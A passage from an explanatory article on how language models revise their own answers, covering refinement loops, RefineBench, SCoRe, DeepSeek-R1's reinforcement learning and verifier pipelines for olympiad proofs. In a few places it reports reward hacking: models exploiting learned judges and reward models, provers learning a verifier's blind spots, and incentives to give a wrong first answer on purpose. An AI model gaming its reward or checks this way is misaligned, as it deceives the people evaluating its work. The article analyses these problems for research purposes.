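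A perfect check means that CL = 1, because the loop stops whenever the answer is right. The limit becomes CS / CS, or 100%, as long as CS is above zero:

Aₜ = 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ × (1 − A₀)

With oracle stopping, a model that starts at 60% accuracy with CS = 0.20 reaches about 96% after ten rounds. Oracle stopping overstates how well a model revises, because even a reviser that rarely succeeds will eventually reach the correct answer.

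Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, with eight sets of questions. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions were close. They also forced Llama 3 8B to start at accuracies between 0% and 100%, and its accuracy always ended up at about the same level. However, the program in these experiments only showed the model its previous answer and asked the question again, without having it write a critique. The results therefore directly support the theory for simple re-asking, but give less support for loops like Self-Refine.

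### Do the rates stay constant?

The recurrence is true by definition if CL and CS can differ from round to round. It can be used to predict accuracy only if they stay the same, and Yang and colleagues show evidence of this only for Llama 3 8B. Constant rates are reasonable for a single question if the model is given only its last answer. They are harder to justify for a whole test, because the questions that are still wrong after a few rounds tend to be ones the model can't fix.

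Suppose a model with a perfect check starts at 60% accuracy. Half of its wrong answers are on questions where each revision has a 40% chance of success, and the rest are on questions it will never get right. The average CS in the first round is 0.20, so the recurrence predicts that accuracy will rise to 68%, then 74.4%, and eventually 100%. Accuracy would in fact rise to 68%, then 72.8%, and never pass 80%. The two match after the first round, so measuring only that round would not reveal the error.

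GPT-3.5's results on CommonsenseQA don't fit the theory well either. It scored 75.8% at first, 38.1% after one round and 41.8% after two. Constant rates would produce these scores only if CL were about 36% and CS about 46%. The model would then have been more likely to finish with a right answer if it had started with a wrong one. Either the rates changed between rounds, or the instruction to find problems was leading the model to change whatever answer it had.

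### Supplying the checklist

Much of the early research used questions with a single correct answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Some came from the California bar exam and essay questions set by South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 marked every answer against the checklist, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion.

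The researchers tested 34 models, many of them reasoning models, giving each up to five turns. Without any feedback, the change in the pass rate between the first and fifth turns ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%. Two models then received the complete checklist after their first answer, without being told which criteria they had failed. In another condition, the program did tell models which ones they had failed. These are the percentages of answers that passed:

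| Model | Information given | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complete checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed criteria | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Complete checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Failed criteria | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

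At the fifth turn, Gemini scored 44.5 points higher with the checklist than without it. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but struggle to identify what needs correcting. Another experiment supports this. When the program gave models only half of the criteria, they addressed those and mostly failed to fix the others.

But finding a fault requires knowing the standard and noticing where the draft falls short of it. The complete checklist provides only the standard, so most of Gemini's gain came from learning what the examiners wanted. Telling it where it had fallen short added another 19 points. Since the researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, a criterion might also reveal part of the required content. The objection to Self-Refine's prompts applies here too. A fair test of revision would include the checklist in the first prompt, and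 the first draft might then be nearly as good as the fifth.

Some models improved without feedback on particular tasks, though the averages don't show it. On the law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 barely improved on RefineBench as a whole but revised its answers effectively on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. So the claim that models can't correct themselves doesn't hold for every model and task.

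DeepSeek-R1 learned in training to check its work and backtrack, but it did so mostly on its first answer. After that turn, its reasoning was 70% shorter. In one example, by the third turn, it was treating its solution as complete and in need of no real changes.

Its results also suggest that the rates at which a model keeps right answers and fixes wrong ones change from one round of revision to the next. Lee and colleagues report the shares of answers that changed or stayed the same, which imply that DeepSeek-R1 kept about 94% of its right answers between the first and second turns, but only 57% between the second and third. The share of wrong answers that it fixed rose from about 3% to 14%, so a forecast based on its first round of revision would have been badly wrong.

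### When the feedback is exact

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 19 models could correct their drafts when given complete and accurate feedback, without having to find the faults themselves. They used writing tasks that ordinary code can check. Some tasks required an exact number of words and certain phrases, others required particular words in particular places, and the rest combined requirements such as a number of sentences and a list of forbidden words. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions.

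Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The strongest models of 2026 therefore had almost no trouble using exact feedback on these tasks. Most of the other models struggled, and size did not reliably predict which ones. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while the larger Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%.

Better first drafts explained only part of the differences. When Jiang and colleagues gave two models the same drafts from Qwen3 14B to bring to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded with 84.6% of them and Qwen3 14B with 15.8%. In another test, they varied how many words the program told a model to add or remove, and some models routinely changed the length too little. One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged for any request between removing ten words and adding twenty.

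This loop had a perfect check, so CL was 1, and the theory predicts steady progress towards 100% if CS stays above zero. In practice, many runs got stuck. Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs included an exact copy of an earlier draft. Runs that had repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. When a model keeps returning the same faulty text, CS for that case is effectively zero, so further rounds don't help.

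The researchers suspected that the growing record of past drafts was keeping models stuck, so in some runs they deleted it and kept only the current draft and its feedback. When Llama 3.1 8B was repeating itself on exact-length tasks, deleting the record made it 42 percentage points more likely to write something new on its next attempt, but only 11 points more likely to finish successfully. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 and 5 points. On some other tasks, deleting the record made models more likely to stay stuck.

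None of these tasks required much reasoning. A model told that its text is nine words too long knows almost exactly what to do, but if it is told that its proof is wrong at line 12, it still has most of the work to do. So the near-perfect scores here don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 could use accurate criticism equally well on hard problems.

### Refining or resampling

With the same number of calls, the better choice between refining one draft and voting among many depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes. At the earlier rates, CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.20, a model with a 60% chance of getting each question right would reach 73.7% accuracy after one draft and four rounds of criticism and revision, which take nine calls in total. If there is only one tempting wrong answer, a vote among nine drafts gets about the same accuracy, 73.3%.

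Voting does better than this if the wrong answers differ from one another, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Only a method that changes the drafts can help with that kind of mistake.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, combined the two approaches. Their program generates eight drafts. In each of four rounds, the model continues or rewrites each draft, criticises the result and corrects it, and at the end the eight final answers go to a vote. They tested four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. This table compares average accuracy across the five sets:

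| Model | Vote among eight drafts | Vote among eight refined drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 24.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 22.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 44.6 |

Refinement helped every model on average, without any outside information about the answers, but it also used far more computation. The plain vote takes eight calls, one per draft, while refinement adds three calls per draft in each of four rounds, for a total of 104. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of drafts, not total computation. They argue that more drafts would have helped little, because on the 2024 AIME, 32 drafts from one model contained only about two and a half distinct lines of reasoning on average. That is a good reason to expect a vote among 104 drafts to do worse than the refined version, but they didn't test this.

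The critic also contributes less than the overall gains suggest. On the MATH500 set, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% with a plain vote to 58.0% with the full method, but it still reached 55.6% when it kept rewriting its solutions without any criticism. For some models and rounds, the corrections made individual drafts worse on balance, though the final vote masked the decline.

A worked example in the paper, meant to show the critic catching a flaw, shows that faulty reasoning can still produce a correct final answer. The problem is to find an angle in a triangle where sides AB and BC are equal, and the draft already has the right answer, 28°. In the second round, the model's argument becomes muddled, and the critic objects, but on the basis of a right angle that isn't in the problem. The critic's own equation would make the unknown angle −34°. The reviser ignores that equation and writes a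 new argument that reaches 28° again. Bilal and colleagues describe the new argument as valid, but it puts the triangle's equal angles at B and C, when they should be at A and C.

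## DeepSeek-R1 and SCoRe: training the loop into the model

Self-Refine and similar loops don't change the model's weights, so the quality of the criticism is limited by what the model has already learned. Developers can also train a model to revise. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models to improve their answers on a second attempt. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models to draft, check and revise within a single chain of thought, with no outside code between the steps.

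### Why copying corrections fails

The obvious way to teach a model to revise its answers is to collect successful corrections and train it to imitate them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. The model answered each problem, was told to correct any errors, and answered again without knowing whether its first answer was right. The figures are percentages of all problems.

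| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitating artificial pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
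| The same, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two imitation methods in the table are versions of STaR. Imitation mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged, and Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes the mistakes the model makes. As training on the artificial pairs went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old drafts and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, repeating the draft with few or no changes is an easy habit to learn.

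Reinforcement learning solves the first problem, because the model practises on its own current drafts, but it doesn't solve the second. A model can earn full reward by learning to correct mistakes, or by learning to get the training problems right on the first attempt and then repeating the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to repetition. Both attempts improved, but the second attempt's gain over the first didn't grow.

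### Rewarding improvement

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from the original model's. The first attempts therefore keep containing the old mistakes, and the model can increase its reward only by correcting them.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

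r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, chosen here for illustration, the totals are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

This appears to reward the model for getting its first answer wrong on purpose. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do that, since its first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

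The second attempt reached 64.4%. In one problem, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). The model's first attempt reached 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. Its second attempt replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

SCoRe's reported gain of 15.6 points is the change in how much accuracy shifts between the first and second attempts, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of it came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of all problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems where a wrong answer was corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although there were also fewer wrong answers to fix. The chance of keeping a right answer rose from about 70% to 98%, and the chance of fixing a wrong one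 from 10% to 14.5%. If those rates held over many rounds of revision, accuracy would level off at about 86% instead of 24%. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision, so nobody knows whether the rates would hold.

A model trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once got 61.8% on its first attempt, so SCoRe's second call added less than three points. The second call helped more with programming. After training on other programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second on HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks, while the untrained model improved from 53.7% to 56.7%.

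SCoRe also outperformed independent sampling when both used the same number of samples. Voting among 32 independent solutions improved accuracy on the mathematics problems by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions, revising each one and then voting improved it by 10.5 points. Trained revision can therefore be a better use of computation than more drafts, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that debate between untrained copies of a model was no better than more drafts.

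### From two attempts to one long chain

OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first prominent reasoning model, but OpenAI revealed little about how it trained it.

DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started its experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a base model, which is pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions. It gave the model no worked solutions to copy. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, then used simple rules to give one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly. A program could compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run code against tests. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It avoided using a trained model as the judge because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale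 training.

The training algorithm, GRPO, works by comparing attempts at the same question:

1. The model writes 16 responses to a question.
2. The rules give each response a reward.
3. The algorithm works out how far each reward is above or below the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable, with limits on how far the model can move.

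For response i with reward rᵢ, step 3 gives the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, leaving aside the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes have a strong effect. Every token in a response shares the same advantage. If a response contains a mistake, a check that finds it and a correct answer, all three become more probable, but over many responses training most strengthens the habits that tend to lead to correct answers.

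DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or over five million responses in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among several answers raised it to 86.7%. By the first sense of general intelligence, this is a big gain in one area. Chollet's measure would also take into account the millions of scored attempts used to achieve it.

The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. They increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, though nobody had rewarded length or told the model to check its work. Partway through training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek's example of this "aha moment" is a problem about the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again. But in the published excerpt, the new attempt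 begins by squaring both sides as before, so "wait" does not prove that the model found an error.

Even the stopping rule is learned, since the model decides when to end its reasoning and answer.

### Can the base model already do it?

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% might mean that the model learned new ways to solve problems, or that it learned to consistently use methods it had previously managed only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

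Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The expected scores are:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better at answering once, but the base model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts.

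Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about nine points when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

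Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains of thought for 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, raised scores no matter how many attempts the model was given.

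*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) also supports their view. It describes a program that repeatedly resamples parts of a base model's draft, guided by the probabilities the model assigns to the text. On tests of mathematics, code and science, single answers from this process were nearly as good as those from a model trained with GRPO, and sometimes better in fields that model was not trained on. A loop outside the model can apparently do much of what the training does, though it needs more computation for each answer.

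Pass@k measures how often at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which is of little use without a verifier to pick out the correct one. With a good verifier, the model might be a better drafter before reinforcement learning than after it.

### What training can add

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure used by Yue and colleagues. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes that this kind of training does promote correct reasoning.

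Other researchers have replied by changing the training problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pre-training covered arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that a model could solve within 128 attempts. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, increased the share of longer problems it could solve by up to 42 points. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. On this account, the earlier study by Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because pre-training had already covered its test problems well.

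With GRPO, some problems are too hard to learn from. If all 16 responses are wrong, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a few solutions written by a teacher model for problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher on average than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues, who also found that a teacher's reasoning can add new abilities. Longer training might add them without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning enlarged the set of problems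 a model could solve.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that we can't say whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities until we specify what the model could do beforehand. His experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One adds 3 to the first digit, and the other moves the first digit to the end, so 52817 becomes 82817 and then 28178. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but they solved none of the 150 test problems that required combining them, in 64 attempts each.

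Reinforcement learning on combined problems didn't help two of the models. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 47.6%. Qu found in its training logs that it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. After 100 worked examples of combined operations, all three models improved substantially.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same pattern for algebra problems. Models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that knew only the separate skills gained nothing. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) is more encouraging and reports that models learn new combinations once their separate skills are strong enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models became good at individual mathematical skills, but their accuracy stayed near zero in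 most cases that needed a new kind of strategy.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports a current consensus that training mostly makes existing successes more reliable, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of what a model can already do. Most of the controlled evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. It suggests that training can extend reasoning a step at a time, provided that the model sometimes succeeds and there is a way to recognise the success.

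### Beyond checkable answers

General intelligence would require reasoning learned in mathematics and code to carry over to tasks where no program can check the result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides little evidence that it does. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model was limited at writing and at answering open-ended factual questions, which DeepSeek attributes to its narrow training. The model also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. It had never been trained to follow ordinary instructions, so some of its weakness may have been in presentation rather than reasoning.

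DeepSeek-R1, the version for general use, needed other kinds of training. DeepSeek started it on thousands of conversational examples, later added examples of writing and other tasks, and used 66,000 pairs of responses to train a reward model for helpfulness. But DeepSeek used rewards for human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led R1 to exploit the reward model. R1's broader competence therefore isn't evidence that mathematical reasoning transferred to other tasks by itself.

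Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested a milder kind of transfer, in which the arithmetic stayed the same and the story changed, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning could extend the skill to hard problems in the new setting if simple problems from that setting made up at least 1% of pre-training, but it failed with 0.1% or none. Large models are trained on text about almost everything, so they may usually meet this condition. However, the experiment included training in the new setting, and every answer was checkable.

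Some researchers are looking for rewards that don't require a known answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes learning to reason from expert demonstrations, and *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of the reasoning. Both start from the observation that the standard training method depends on verifiable tasks. The shortage of verifiers therefore limits this method as well as the outside loops it was meant to replace.

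### Recovering from planted errors

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing habits, models without it should already correct themselves sometimes. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested this by planting errors. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a second model changed something in it, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered text. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15, then noted that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

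These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that ended with a right answer:

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own solution | Error in another model's solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

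The larger ordinary models recovered from the planted errors over a third of the time without being told to look for mistakes. Silver and colleagues conclude that the training of reasoning models amplifies an existing ability. The size of this effect is harder to determine because R1 is also much larger than the other models, and the team couldn't test the ordinary DeepSeek model of the same size. QwQ's results suggest that checking learned in training can depend on a familiar style of writing. Many of the planted errors also contradicted the wording of the problem, which makes them easier to notice than a misreading the model made itself.

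The experiment also provides some evidence on faithfulness, meaning whether the written chain reflects the computation that produced the answer. Changing the text often changed the answer, so the model does use the chain, but the words may still omit or misdescribe what happened inside the network. Training on final answers does little to prevent this because, as with STaR, a bad argument can still reach the right answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this case and tests, among other things, whether a second model can work out the answer from the question and the written reasoning. In a cascade, a critic that reads a reasoning model's chain may therefore be checking an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

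### What an outside loop still adds

Loops outside the model are still useful after training. Voting added almost nine points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score, even though the model already checked its work within each response. RefineBench showed that another unaided review adds much less, but a scaffold can provide information that the model can't get by checking its own work, such as a failed test or a list of unmet criteria.

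A scaffold can also limit each call to what the model does well. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model alone and inside several scaffolds, including the recursive one that keeps a long document outside the context window. They trained on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model alone often scored higher in training but did worse on the long versions. Inside the recursive scaffold, its scores on long tasks stayed close to its training scores because it could split a longer document into more pieces of a familiar size.

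The skill carried over to some new subjects. A model that had learned to sort and count questions in a long text could do the same with spam messages in a text four times as long. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter model for the recursive scaffold. In that scaffold, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model across eight difficult benchmarks and used about half the tokens. The outside program supplied a general way of dividing work, and reinforcement learning taught the model to use it, so Sutton's objection to hand-built structure applies less strongly. Most of the tasks involved finding, ranking or sorting information in long texts. Because the gains came from dividing the work, they provide no evidence that a separate critic helps a model that has already learned to criticise itself.

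## Olympiad proofs: a model as solver and checker

DeepSeek-R1 learned from problems whose final answers a program could compare with a key. That doesn't work for proofs, which are graded on their arguments. Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, asks how many of the n lines covering a triangle of grid points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to either axis or to the line x + y = 0. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. A contestant might guess this from small cases in a few minutes, but would get very little credit without a proof.

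To mark the rest, a checker has to read several pages of prose and notice any step that doesn't follow, because one such step can invalidate an otherwise correct proof. For example, a solution might claim that if A > B and C > D, then A − C > B − D. This is false, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1, yet the error is easy to miss at a glance.

### Six steps with one model

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a draft-and-refine loop for such problems. The same model fills every role, without web search, code or other tools:

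1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer, and asks for partial results if the model can't finish.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. Under a new prompt, the model acts as an IMO grader. It goes through the solution step by step and lists the faults, with orders not to fix them.
4. The model reviews the list and deletes complaints that don't hold up. This step is optional.
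5. The model corrects the solution using the list, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution if it passes five checks out of five, and rejects one that keeps failing.

The list in step 3 separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the reasoning is incomplete. When the checker finds a gap, it treats the step as true and continues, so one report can cover the whole solution. After a critical error, it skips whatever depends on that error and checks the rest.

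Step 4 protects correct solutions from a critic that objects too readily. The reviser can also reject an objection and reword the passage instead, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper.

Step 2 exists partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. A second call gave it another 32,768. Huang and Yang found the first drafts they looked at poor, and saw clear improvement after this step, before the checker ran. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra computation, but they didn't measure how much each step contributed.

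### The score and who marked it

The pipeline solved five of the six problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. (Five out of six is 83.3%, though Huang and Yang give it as 85.7%.) Their baseline comes from MathArena, which tests models on new competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its best for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

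That baseline is stronger than a single attempt, but the comparison doesn't use equal compute, because Huang and Yang ran their whole procedure "some number of times" on each problem. They name no outside grader for their IMO solutions and published the full proofs as their evidence.

A later test is more convincing because it used a competition held after the pipeline's public code came out. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd.

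All three models failed on the IMO's Problem 6, which was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a 2,025 × 2,025 grid. Gemini tried to prove that the obvious figure of 4,048 is the minimum, but the right answer is 2,112. In its proof, it assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile that covers several rows can be left of the uncovered square in one row and right of it in another.

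Models could also reach this score without an outside loop. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems without tools, for 35 points out of 42. According to one of its researchers, the model had very little training specific to the IMO. Former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, with official certification. The pipeline's advantage was that it worked with models anyone could use.

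### Training a checker, and a checker for the checker

It seemed to Huang and Yang that their checker seldom missed a critical error, but they have no figures. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a checker instead of relying on a prompt. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the checker to list a proof's faults and then score it. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the checker's score and s is the experts'.

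Under this reward, a verifier that gives 0 to a proof deserving 0 gets full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's reports, trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The higher ratings may partly reflect how well the verifier learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not the reports are better.

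The prover came next. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find flaws. So the prover had to end each proof with a self-assessment, and its reward was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − \|s′ − s\|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. If m is 1 throughout, the rewards are:

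| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't find a proof does better to admit it than to present a flawed proof as correct, and better still to find and fix the flaws before it finishes. Its self-assessment counts as truthful if it agrees with the verifier, so the prover can also learn the verifier's blind spots.

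As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. The program generated many reports on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults they described. It labelled a proof as flawed if enough reports were confirmed, and as correct if none of them found a real fault. This automated labelling completely replaced human scorers in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues found that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, though a flawed proof would have entered the training data as correct if every report missed its faults.

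For the hardest problems, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. The program started by generating 64 proofs and 64 reports checking each one, which took 4,160 calls to the model. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each separately with eight reports, and generated one revision per pair. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model could usually identify real faults in its own work. The three contests have only 24 problems in total, but the results are good evidence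 that training can make a model a much better judge of its own proofs.

### When the checker passes a wrong proof

A loop that can reject every proof can return no answer, an option that the recurrence for self-correction leaves out. Such a loop can fail often and still be useful, as long as the proofs it accepts are right. That depends on the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs that the checker passes.

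Suppose 5% of drafts are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, 500 are right and 450 of these pass. Another 9,500 are wrong and 475 of these pass. Only 450 of the 925 accepted proofs, or about 49%, are right. In general, if q is the share of drafts that are right, and the checker accepts right drafts at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, the share of accepted proofs that are right is

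qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The number of drafts doesn't appear in the formula because writing ten times as many would multiply the right and wrong proofs equally.

This assumes that each draft is an independent draw with the same 5% chance of being right. On a real problem, that chance might be zero. Every accepted proof would then be wrong, and the chance of accepting at least one in 100 drafts would be 99.4%. Revision also breaks the assumption, because rewriting a draft until the checker accepts it selects for drafts that pass. Wrong proofs revised this way will therefore pass more often than fresh wrong drafts.

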